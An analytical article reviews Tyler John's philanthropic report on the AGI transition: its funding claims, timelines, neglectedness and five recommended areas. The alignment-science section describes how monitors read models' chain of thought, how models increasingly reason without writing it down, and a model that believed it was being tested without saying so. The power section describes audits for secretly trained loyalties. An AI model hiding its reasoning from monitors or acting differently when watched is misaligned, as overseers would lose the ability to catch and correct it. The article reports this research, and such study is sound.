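# The Foundation Layer: Tyler John's philanthropic strategy for the AGI transition

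## What is The Foundation Layer, and who is behind it?

*The Foundation Layer: A philanthropic strategy for the AGI transition* is an online report by Tyler John on what philanthropists should do about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and why they should do it soon. Definitions of AGI vary, but John means AI that can do everything humans can do, and he sees a meaningful chance that it will arrive within a few years. The transition is the period in which companies develop such AI and society adjusts to it. John advises wealthy donors for a living. He also manages The Foundation Layer Fund (the Fund), which takes donations and directs them to the five areas of work the report recommends.

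The Foundation Layer is written for people who have a lot of money to give away, and it requires no technical background. The site's overview page opens with an endorsement from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. The seven chapters form a single argument. After the introduction, "The Exponential Trend" covers the pace of AI progress, and "Civilization-scale Threats" covers what could go wrong: people losing control of AI, new technologies such as engineered bioweapons, and power passing to a very small group. "The Philanthropic Solution" describes what to fund, and "The Case for Philanthropy" explains why private donors should fund it. The next chapter is about political giving and impact investing, which are not charity in the usual sense. The last chapter discusses why the problem remains neglected "for now", which among donors in this field means that it receives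 little money and effort for its importance.

The Foundation Layer has three appendices that are separate from its main argument. One is a primer on how AI works, another discusses whether AI systems could be conscious, meaning whether they could have experiences, and the third tells donors how to get started. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the third recommends particular funds, organisations and advisers. Chapter numbers differ between sources. The Fund's donation page lists the solution as Section III and the case for philanthropy as Section IV, but in March 2026 the contents list on The Foundation Layer's website numbered them IV and V. John may have started counting the introduction as a chapter.

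The title is a construction metaphor. John writes that philanthropists have already been creating "a more secure foundation layer on which society can build". He wants this layer to consist mostly of machine learning research, defensive technology and new forms of governance, and to be in place before AGI arrives, since a foundation is hard to add to a finished building. He holds that donors, on far smaller budgets, have so far matched the contribution of governments and AI companies to making AGI safe and preparing society for it. This claim is hard to test because there is no common unit for comparing grants, laws and company safety teams.

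The publication date is uncertain. Secondary accounts give both 2025 and early 2026, and no primary source confirms either. The report was online by 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki stored a copy of the overview page with links to all the chapters and appendices.

### Tyler John and the Effective Institutions Project

John trained as a philosopher. His Rutgers University dissertation, *Chronopolitanism: political inclusion and the distant future* (2022), addresses longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with future generations, even distant ones. In 2021, he and the philosopher William MacAskill published "Longtermist Institutional Reform". They argued that most governments act in ways starkly at odds with longtermism, and that this political short-termism is not inevitable. The paper appeared in *The Long View*, a collection John edited with Natalie Cargill.

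John went to work at Longview Philanthropy, which Cargill, a barrister, had founded in 2018. According to his staff biography, *Dr Tyler John*, he led its grantmaking on the governance of emerging technologies, especially AI. The biography also lists fellowships at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research and the US National Institutes of Health. His career has been in political theory and philanthropy and includes no machine learning research. It prepared him well to judge which organisations deserve support, but he relies on other people's research on how fast AI will advance.

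After Longview, he worked independently for a period with money from Manifund, a platform that gives people in AI safety, known as regrantors, budgets to grant as they see fit. Manifund described their 2025 budgets as $100,000 or more each, meant for fast grants of $5,000 to $50,000. One regrantor is Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page lists his donations of $20,000 and $30,000 to a project called "Philanthropic advising", which appears to be John's. In the note approving support for John, Manifund cited his record at Longview as a reason to fund some experimentation, and welcomed the prospect of a large biosecurity prize. Manifund also accepted that some details of his plans should stay private, so outsiders know less about this stage of his career than about the others.

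John works at the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), a nonprofit that studies governments, large companies and international bodies and looks for ways to improve their decisions. His title is Senior AI Program Officer, according to the Fund's donation page, Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund*. A machine-written summary of the report calls him EIP's founder, which is almost certainly a mistake. EIP grew out of a working group on institutional decision-making that Ian David Moss, Laura Green and Vicky Clayton announced in December 2020, according to EA Forum's *Effective Institutions Project*. EIP dates its founding to 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Effective Institutions Project (EIP)*, a profile from a conservative research site, names Moss as the founder and as executive director from the start. Moss was still chief executive in 2024, and that year's tax filing does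 not list John among the seven officers and directors.

EIP was recruiting donors to AI well before the report appeared. It published *A Funder's Guide to AI Governance* in September 2023. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give, says in its profile *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* that EIP educates funders "to grow the pie of available funding" and recommends grants to them. The profile also mentions a strategy workshop whose participants planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024. In a 2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Officer / Correspondent*, EIP took credit for coordinating money for two organisations that helped to pass "the first major AI legislation in the Western world". It did not name them, so the claim is difficult to check.

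Some of the money for this recruiting came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *Effective Institutions Project AI Governance Work*, it recommended $400,000 over two years for EIP's fundraising, philanthropic advising, research and outreach on AI governance. So a report urging new donors to join the field comes from an organisation that the field's largest donor has paid to find them. This doesn't count against the argument, but it places John well inside the community whose work he recommends.

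### How the money moves

A donor adviser is a person or organisation that helps wealthy people choose where to give. These clients often have large ambitions but no staff. Liz Givens, director of partnerships at Coefficient Giving, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the donors who work with the organisation tend to be individuals who do not necessarily want to build "a whole foundation or a big team".

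The adviser does what a foundation's staff would otherwise do. Typically, the donor first explains what they care about and how much they plan to spend. The adviser then studies the field, finds organisations that might use the money well, questions them about their plans and budgets, and writes a recommendation. If the donor accepts it, they pay the grantee, perhaps from a family foundation, and the money need never pass through the adviser's accounts. Longview moves most of its money this way, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an August 2026 digest of who pays for AI safety work. EIP's advertisement describes similar duties for its programme officers, who search for grant opportunities, assess proposals and advise "donor partners".

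With a fund, the donor pays first and somebody else chooses the grantees later. Donors give to the Fund through Every.org, a donation website, and the recipient is EIP, whose tax number appears on the page. In a fund of this type, the gift would usually then belong to EIP, and John, as manager, would look for grantees within the five areas for EIP to pay. The donation page confirms the areas and the manager, but it doesn't list past grants or explain how John chooses grantees or whose approval he needs. It lists John as the contact for people who want help with major donations, so a large donor may well end up taking his advice and paying grantees directly.

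EIP is a 501(c)(3), the US tax code's designation for a charity. Donors can generally deduct their gifts, but the charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group may lobby for its cause without limit, but its donors usually get no deduction. A reader persuaded by the chapter on political giving in John's report therefore could not use the Fund to back a candidate, and would have to fund a large lobbying campaign some other way.

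The main Every.org page for Effective Institutions Project (EIP) could confuse a careful donor, because it describes EIP as "hosted at Nine Muses Foundation" but lists the tax number of Effective Institutions Project Inc, a nonprofit in Albany, New York, with filings from 2023 onward. Hosting of this kind lets an established charity receive money for a project that isn't a legal entity. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation's records list its 2022 grant to EIP under Nine Muses. The line about hosting is probably left over from before EIP incorporated.

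### The $70 million figure

Secondary accounts of the project mention more than 100 grants and $70 million, but these figures are almost certainly not the Fund's own record.

EIP's accounts are the first reason for doubt. Grantable's *Effective Institutions Project Inc*, a profile drawn from US tax filings, puts EIP's 2024 revenue at $1.7 million and its spending at about $728,000. EIP made two grants that year, the only ones in its 2023 and 2024 filings: $25,000 to Third Plateau, a consultancy, and $17,000 to the research group Rethink Priorities. They average $21,000, whereas $70 million over 100 grants would average $700,000.

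Those filings end before the report appeared, so large sums could have passed through EIP in 2025 or 2026. EIP's own forecast makes that unlikely. In the job advertisement, which was posted in September 2025 but seems to date from the spring, EIP expected to "oversee" at least $40 million in grantmaking over two years, across peace and security, global health and democracy as well as AI. To handle sums that large, a single AI fund would have had to quickly exceed the forecast for the whole organisation.

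Payouts of $70 million would also have been conspicuous, because they would have exceeded the roughly $60 million that Longview directed in all of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders, including some that gave as little as $3 million that year, but it does not list the Fund. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses and its list could have gaps, but it is very unlikely to have missed a funder that large.

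The $70 million more likely covers grants John worked on over his career, at Longview and afterwards, most of which other people paid for. Advisers commonly present their experience this way. According to the Skoll Foundation's short biography of Ian David Moss, EIP's chief executive, his work has "guided" more than a quarter of a billion dollars in grants and spending, far more than EIP has ever held. For John, the sum is plausible but large. By the bulletin's figures, Longview directed less than $30 million to AI safety in 2024, so $70 million would take several years at that rate, or a few very large gifts.

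An adviser, the adviser's employer and the donor can each count the same grant in their totals, and none of those totals shows how much the donor would have given without advice. Read as a career total, the $70 million is fair evidence that John has experience with large grants. It doesn't show how much the Fund has raised or spent, and neither of EIP's donation pages gives either figure.

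## Why does it say philanthropists should act now?

John's case for giving soon rests on five claims:

1. AGI may be only a few years away.
2. It brings three threats to civilisation as a whole: people losing control of AI, new "dual-use" technologies that can do harm as well as good, such as engineered bioweapons, and power passing to a very small group.
3. The solutions are mostly clear and tractable, meaning that money and effort could make real progress on them.
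4. There is little time to put them in place.
5. Small philanthropic sums have already done as much as governments and AI companies to make AGI safe.

The first four claims are reasons for somebody to act, and the fifth is a reason for donors in particular to do so. The fifth holds only if the field is still short of money, which John maintains it is, "for now". That assumption has become dated faster than the rest of the argument.

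### How soon AGI might arrive

John makes his case for short timelines in the chapter "The Exponential Trend". Forecasters who argue this way take a measure of AI ability that has doubled at regular intervals and assume it will keep doubling. If ability has to grow by a factor of N to match people, and it doubles every d months, the wait is d × log₂(N) months. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is a thousandfold and the doubling time is six months. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so AGI would be five years away. If the gap were two thousandfold, AGI would arrive only six months later, so even a large error in the estimated gap changes the date little. The doubling time matters much more, since a doubling time of twelve months would make the wait ten years. The forecast also fails if the measure leaves out something important about human work.

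The evidence from late 2026 supports the trend better for some kinds of work than for others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They acknowledge rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but think AI is falling further behind on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents can conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This result matters because many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research. But the tests used models from mid-2026, and the three researchers plan to repeat them regularly as models improve.

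Some of the danger may arrive before AGI does. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, as Bilge reported in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI. "Critical" is the highest risk rating in OpenAI's safety framework, and a model could receive it while still being poor at much of what people do.

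Kapoor and colleagues' main objection is that even after the capability exists, the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace at which AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so cures would still arrive slowly unless somebody reforms the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

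If they are right, John could be correct about when AGI arrives and wrong about how quickly everything else follows. But the objection applies more to some of his three threats than to others. Slow institutions delay new medicines and job losses, but someone building a weapon doesn't need to run a clinical trial. They also delay the defences. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay that a coalition of 23 people from different sectors and political perspectives contributed to and supported, describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled them for every customer. The essay treats the episode as a sign that capability is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it. If so, bottlenecks are a reason to start early.

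Kapoor and colleagues also want more preparation. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central, and they have founded a nonprofit research organisation, STABL, partly to study how to improve it. Resilience costs money, so a donor who shared their view would still have plenty to fund. The main change would be less emphasis on alignment and on keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

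### The threats, and how clear the solutions are

The fear about control is that developers train AI systems to behave well but can't check what the systems will do once they are more capable than the people overseeing them. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, has warned that such systems could act in ways beyond human control. The dual-use threat is that AI can give attackers as well as defenders skills that used to require a team of specialists. AI could also concentrate power. Rulers and company heads have always needed soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do everything those people do, whoever controls it needs far fewer of them.

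To show how concentrated power already is, The Foundation Layer says that seven companies "account for 24% of global GDP". This can't be right. The world produces more than $110 trillion a year, so the seven would have to produce over $26 trillion of it. No company had sales of even $1 trillion in 2025, so together they sold less than $7 trillion, or about 6% of world output. Even that overstates their contribution to GDP, because sales include the value of whatever a company bought from its suppliers. The 24% almost certainly comes from dividing the companies' total stock market value by annual world GDP. Market value is relevant because it reflects how much profit investors expect these companies to make in future, but the 24% figure greatly exaggerates their share of today's economy.

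The claim that solutions are mostly clear is most convincing for defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, many of which donors could pay for now. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, all of which people know how to make. It also proposes securing organisations that can't afford to defend themselves against AI-assisted hackers.

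Alignment methods that work on today's models "may not hold up tomorrow", according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute spread its grants across mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, which is sensible when nobody knows which approach will work. Concentration of power may be harder still to address, because the people best placed to prevent it include some who would gain from it. This uncertainty is a reason to fund research, but it also makes it riskier to promise a donor that the answer will arrive in time.

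### What donors did in the Cold War

John's precedent is the Cold War, when private donors helped society live with nuclear weapons. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meetings continued and gave Soviet and Western scientists an unofficial way to discuss arms control when official talks were going badly. Foundations also helped build security studies, the academic study of war, deterrence and defence. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, says philanthropists paid for university centres, student exchanges, think tanks and Russian-language training.

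Historians usually give Pugwash some credit for laying the groundwork for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. In 1995 the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders. But governments negotiated the treaties, and after the Cuban missile crisis they had strong reasons of their own to do so. Nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened without Eaton's money.

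The foundations were also less independent than the precedent suggests. Some worked with the CIA, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Philanthropists vs. Communism* credits this "quiet partnership" with much of the intellectual capital that helped the West resist communism. Philanthropy Roundtable is a donors' association with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but critics of the big foundations also consider them highly influential, and object that their influence served American dominance. The Ford Foundation was close to the US government, although the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Old Money, New Order* quotes one of its officials as writing that it kept the CIA at a "prudent distance". In the early 1950s a congressional committee investigated whether foundations were funding subversion. The arrangement with the CIA collapsed after the press began to criticise it in the 1960s.

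The Cold War is good evidence that donors can cheaply support experts and ideas that governments later use, but weaker evidence that donors can match governments, because so much of their influence passed through governments. That influence also took a long time. A student who learned Russian on a foundation's money in 1950 might have advised a president in 1970, but John thinks society may have only a few years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Countering the AI Arms Race* draws nearly the opposite lesson from philanthropy's history, which is that lasting change rarely comes from quick, reactive measures and that donors should value "prudence over speed".

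### Is the problem still neglected?

John's claim that donors have matched governments and companies is easier to believe about the past. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, a foundation-backed science funder, recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* that AI was "kind of sleepy" ten years earlier, which left room for donors to influence the field. By 2017, one initiative on the ethics and governance of AI had raised $26 million, a large sum for the subject at the time. Budgets for technical work were still small in 2024, when Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Early donations to an empty field can accomplish a lot, but John's readers would be giving to one that has grown quickly.

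The August 2026 digest of AI safety funders makes it possible to estimate how quickly. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
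| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

The total more than triples in a year. Many of the numbers are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is based on the assumption that Longview will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. Two of the smaller funders have no 2026 estimate. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to one another. But even if every dollar Longview directed also appeared in another funder's row, the total would still rise from about $0.5 billion to $1.4 billion.

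The table also omits funding for a coalition called Humanity AI. In October 2025, ten foundations committed $500 million to it over five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). That averages $100 million a year, though the programme's aims are broader than AI safety.

However, there is evidence that good researchers can't get funding. A machine-written summary of The Foundation Layer describes a British call for alignment research that drew 832 applications seeking $320 million. This is the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a joint effort of governments, companies and philanthropists. The institute reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It doesn't give the total requested, but $320 million is plausible, since that averages about $385,000 per application and the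 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The project began with £15 million and grew to £27 million, or roughly $36 million. It funded 60 projects, about one in fourteen of those that applied.

The institute shortlisted only 101 proposals, so the other $280 million or so should not be counted as good work that went unfunded. A donor who wanted to fill a gap could have started with the 41 proposals that the institute shortlisted and then rejected. Funding them at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million, which is small beside the totals in the table. The budget may have kept the shortlist short, so the shortfall could be larger. The institute promised another round for the summer of 2026, but a later notice on the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

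Much more money for philanthropy may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard (2026) values at $112 billion in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company is also putting 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the IPO price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Including the shares set aside to match employees' donations, Anthropic expects about a fifth of the company to go to public benefit (AFP, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). That would be around $300 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI adds about $130 billion.

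In an earlier, lower estimate in May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at roughly $370 billion, according to The Next Web. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive another $1.85 billion a year, slightly more than everyone in the table expects to give in 2026.

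Nobody has to pay it out on that schedule. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the shares could lose value before then. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company, so it has no minimum payout and can choose how much to disclose.

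The new donors' priorities matter as much as their wealth. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. It has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possibility and ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or politics. Many of Anthropic's employees may prefer global health or animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation is concentrating its resilience money on areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

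"Neglected, for now" was a reasonable description of AI safety in 2025, but it is too broad by the end of 2026. It still fits political advocacy and independent scrutiny of the AI companies, which money from those companies is badly suited to support. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told the news site Semafor that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He added that the American and British AI institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and argued that philanthropy should fund public goods until regulators are ready. These are better reasons for donors to give than a general shortage of money, and they would still hold after the new wealth arrives. They don't show, however, that organisations can absorb so much money.

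### Giving now or later

Even a donor who accepts all five claims could decide to wait. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill makes a case for saving some money until an "intelligence explosion", when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. He reasons that philanthropists mostly pay for skilled work, which AI could soon do far more cheaply. A donor could then use AI to research biodefence, information security, how AI models work, or neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics.

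A rough calculation shows the appeal of waiting. Suppose a foundation saves $100 for three years at 10% a year, ending with about $133, while the price of a given piece of research falls by 90%. The foundation can then buy about thirteen times as much research as it could have at the start. Waiting is better unless research has become less than a thirteenth as useful by then. That could happen if the important decisions have already been made, or if AI companies and governments are buying the same research for themselves.

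Forethought also discusses the chance that donors' values will change while they wait. One remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. MacAskill's deeper worry is that people may only be able to learn to give well at large scale by trying things in the real world, one after another, in which case no amount of AI labour would make up for a late start.

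The EA Forum post *Contra MacAskill on saving money* argues against waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, because that looks a lot like letting AI take over. It favours spending while people "still have some power in the world". It also argues that donations now create more opportunities to donate in one to five years, because somebody has to found the organisations and train the people that later money will support. This seems right to me for institutions, but less so for research that AI could do from scratch.

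The same disagreement has come up over the OpenAI Foundation. In *USD1 billion is not enough*, another EA Forum discussion, one participant suggests that many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. The foundation could only make that offer if its stake more than doubled in value every year, which would make OpenAI worth about $50 trillion. Shares in AI companies could conceivably grow that much if AGI arrives, and a donor who holds them would then have the most money in the scenario where it is most needed, though by then it might be too late to spend it.

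Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, presumably because they can fund the best opportunities available today without exhausting them. John writes for people with a lot of money, for whom waiting makes the most sense. A large donor can do both, paying now for the people and organisations that take years to build and holding back money for work that AI may soon do cheaply. On this view, John is right that donors should start now, but that doesn't mean they should spend most of their money now.

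## What does it tell donors to fund?

John recommends funding five areas: alignment science, nonproliferation, defensive technology, work to keep power from concentrating, and the talent and infrastructure that the rest depend on. Effective Institutions Project lists all five on the Fund's donation page. Most of the specific examples, such as germ-killing lamps and chip tracking, come from a machine-written summary of The Foundation Layer, so John's wording may differ.

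### Alignment science

Alignment science is research to make AI systems reliably follow instructions, and it addresses the threat of people losing control of them. The money mostly pays for researchers and computing time. The summary names interpretability, which is the study of a model's inner workings, and faithful written reasoning. Either could help people catch a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check.

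Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning so that it can stop a harmful plan in time. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and outputs than when they also saw the reasoning, and that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable".

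This bet looks worse at the end of 2026, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. AISI measured the difficulty of the maths problems that models can solve without showing their work. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In May 2026 AISI had judged that existing oversight largely worked, but listed more than twenty ways it could degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

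The causes are hard to remove. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, can make it better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Better prediction and more practice make models more useful, so developers are unlikely to give them up for the sake of monitoring. Grants for faithful reasoning may therefore keep monitoring useful for a few more years, which could still be very valuable if the dangerous period is short.

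Interpretability is the obvious fallback, since it doesn't rely on what a model writes. But its goals have changed too. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its priorities because a complete account had proved difficult and the company needed to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computers. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, had described a similar change in Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.

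One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns the long list of numbers representing the model's internal state into a short description. The other receives only the description and is trained to recover the numbers. Both get a higher reward the closer the recovered numbers are to the originals. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

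The training rewards a description when the second copy can rebuild the numbers from it, but doesn't directly reward truth. A description could be plausible and wrong, so the researchers checked their case studies by other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Two of the best-resourced teams have moved away from seeking full understanding. If they moved because it is too hard, donors should probably do the same. If they moved because companies need results soon, the long-term work has become more neglected, and donors who can wait for results would achieve more by funding it. John's short timelines favour the practical work. Grantees outside the companies can do some of it, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models.

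Donors can also fund research on supervising models that nobody fully trusts, so that people can get useful work from them while limiting the harm they could do.

### Nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and checking that parties follow agreements about them. The summary lists model evaluations, security for model weights, and AI chip tracking.

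An evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen. It reduces the danger only if somebody acts on a bad result, for instance by delaying a release. Founders Pledge praises the testing by American and British government institutes, but considers the EU furthest ahead because its AI Office was due to gain binding powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. Companies are also becoming somewhat more open to outside evaluators. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Evaluators who depend on the company for their income are less free to criticise it, so funding independent evaluators is a good use of donors' money. But a model that recognises a test may behave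 differently, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests, so evaluations of a model's tendencies partly depend on progress in alignment science.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation identified 38 ways to attack weights and proposed five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for security, so donors can probably add more by funding shared standards and research that no single company would pay for. Protection against theft doesn't help once a developer lets anyone download its weights.

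Chips are easier to track than software because they are physical objects with few makers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of them. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A government that wanted to know who could train such a model could start with the few companies that sell the chips.

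After it is sold, a chip could help to prove its location. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns the number with a signature that only that chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal had to go both ways. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The method wouldn't reveal what the chip is computing, and owners of older chips may be unable to use it.

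AI chips are poorly tracked today. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. This uncertainty is itself a reason to fund better tracking. The Fund also wants technology to verify compliance with international treaties. No treaty yet limits the training of powerful AI, so a donor would be betting that governments will eventually want one, and that they will agree more readily if inspectors already have the tools.

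### Defensive technology

The Fund's page defines this area narrowly, as technology to defend against AI-enabled pandemics. The summary's examples are far-UVC light and glycol vapours, which both clean indoor air. Cleaner air can protect people from an engineered virus before anyone has identified it, whereas vaccines and drugs usually have to match a particular disease.

Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light, typically 222 nanometres. It damages viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates the outer layers of human skin and eyes, so lamps can run while people are in the room. The summary repeats a claim that far-UVC inactivates 90% of coronaviruses in 8 minutes, which matches a figure in *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses* (Buonanno and colleagues, 2020).

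The researchers sprayed two common-cold coronaviruses into a chamber and passed the droplets in front of a lamp. For one of the viruses, a dose of 1.2 millijoules per square centimetre left one in a thousand virus particles infectious. They then calculated how long it would take to deliver that dose in a room at the exposure limit of the time, about 3 millijoules per square centimetre per hour. The 8-minute figure is therefore a projection from the chamber results to a room.

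Each equal dose inactivates the same fraction of whatever virus remains, which makes the decay exponential. If a tenth survives every 8 minutes, the surviving share after t minutes is

S(t) = 10^(−t/8)

After 16 minutes, the light has inactivated about 99% of the virus, and after 24 minutes, 99.9%. This assumes that all the air receives the full dose, that other coronaviruses are equally sensitive, and that nobody is releasing more virus.

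The last assumption fails when an infected person is in the room. The virus then builds up until it is removed as fast as the person breathes it out. The decay rate above is equivalent to replacing the air about 17 times an hour. In a room whose ventilation already replaces the air three times an hour, the lamps would raise the total to about 20 and lower the steady level of virus by roughly 85%. The reduction would usually be smaller in real rooms, because the limit applies where people are most exposed and other parts of the room get less light. The lamps also produce some ozone, and they do little to prevent transmission between two people talking at close range.

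Glycol vapours collect on airborne droplets and chemically inactivate the germs inside. Robertson and colleagues found in 1941 that propylene glycol vapour protected mice from airborne influenza. Theatres already use glycols to make fog, so a building might be able to start using them quickly in an emergency. Donors could fund the missing research on whether the vapour is safe to breathe over the long term and whether it prevents infections in ordinary buildings.

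Donors can tell whether their money worked more easily in this area than in the other four, because researchers can compare infection rates in buildings with and without the equipment. The area is also attracting new money. In *AI 時代のレジリエンス*, the Japanese version of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience plan, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Resilience covers more than pandemics, but a new donor should still ask which air-cleaning studies the foundation has left unfunded.

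### Distributing power

The fourth area is meant to stop a very small group from using AI to take control. On its page, the Fund proposes auditing models, using AI to help society coordinate, keeping advanced AI under human oversight, and economic mechanism design, which means designing rules that lead self-interested people to produce a result that is good for everyone.

AI companies write specifications for how their models should behave. An audit checks whether a model follows its specification, and whether someone has secretly trained it to favour a particular person, such as the company's chief executive. Such loyalty would be especially dangerous in models that run government offices or armies. Some evidence suggests that auditors could find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the translation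 tool did better than those without it, and some succeeded without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave. However, the tool needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

AI for social coordination would help large groups reach agreements, making them harder to divide or ignore. The summary's example is the "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). British participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One AI model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system chose the statement with the broadest predicted support, collected the group's criticisms and wrote a revised version.

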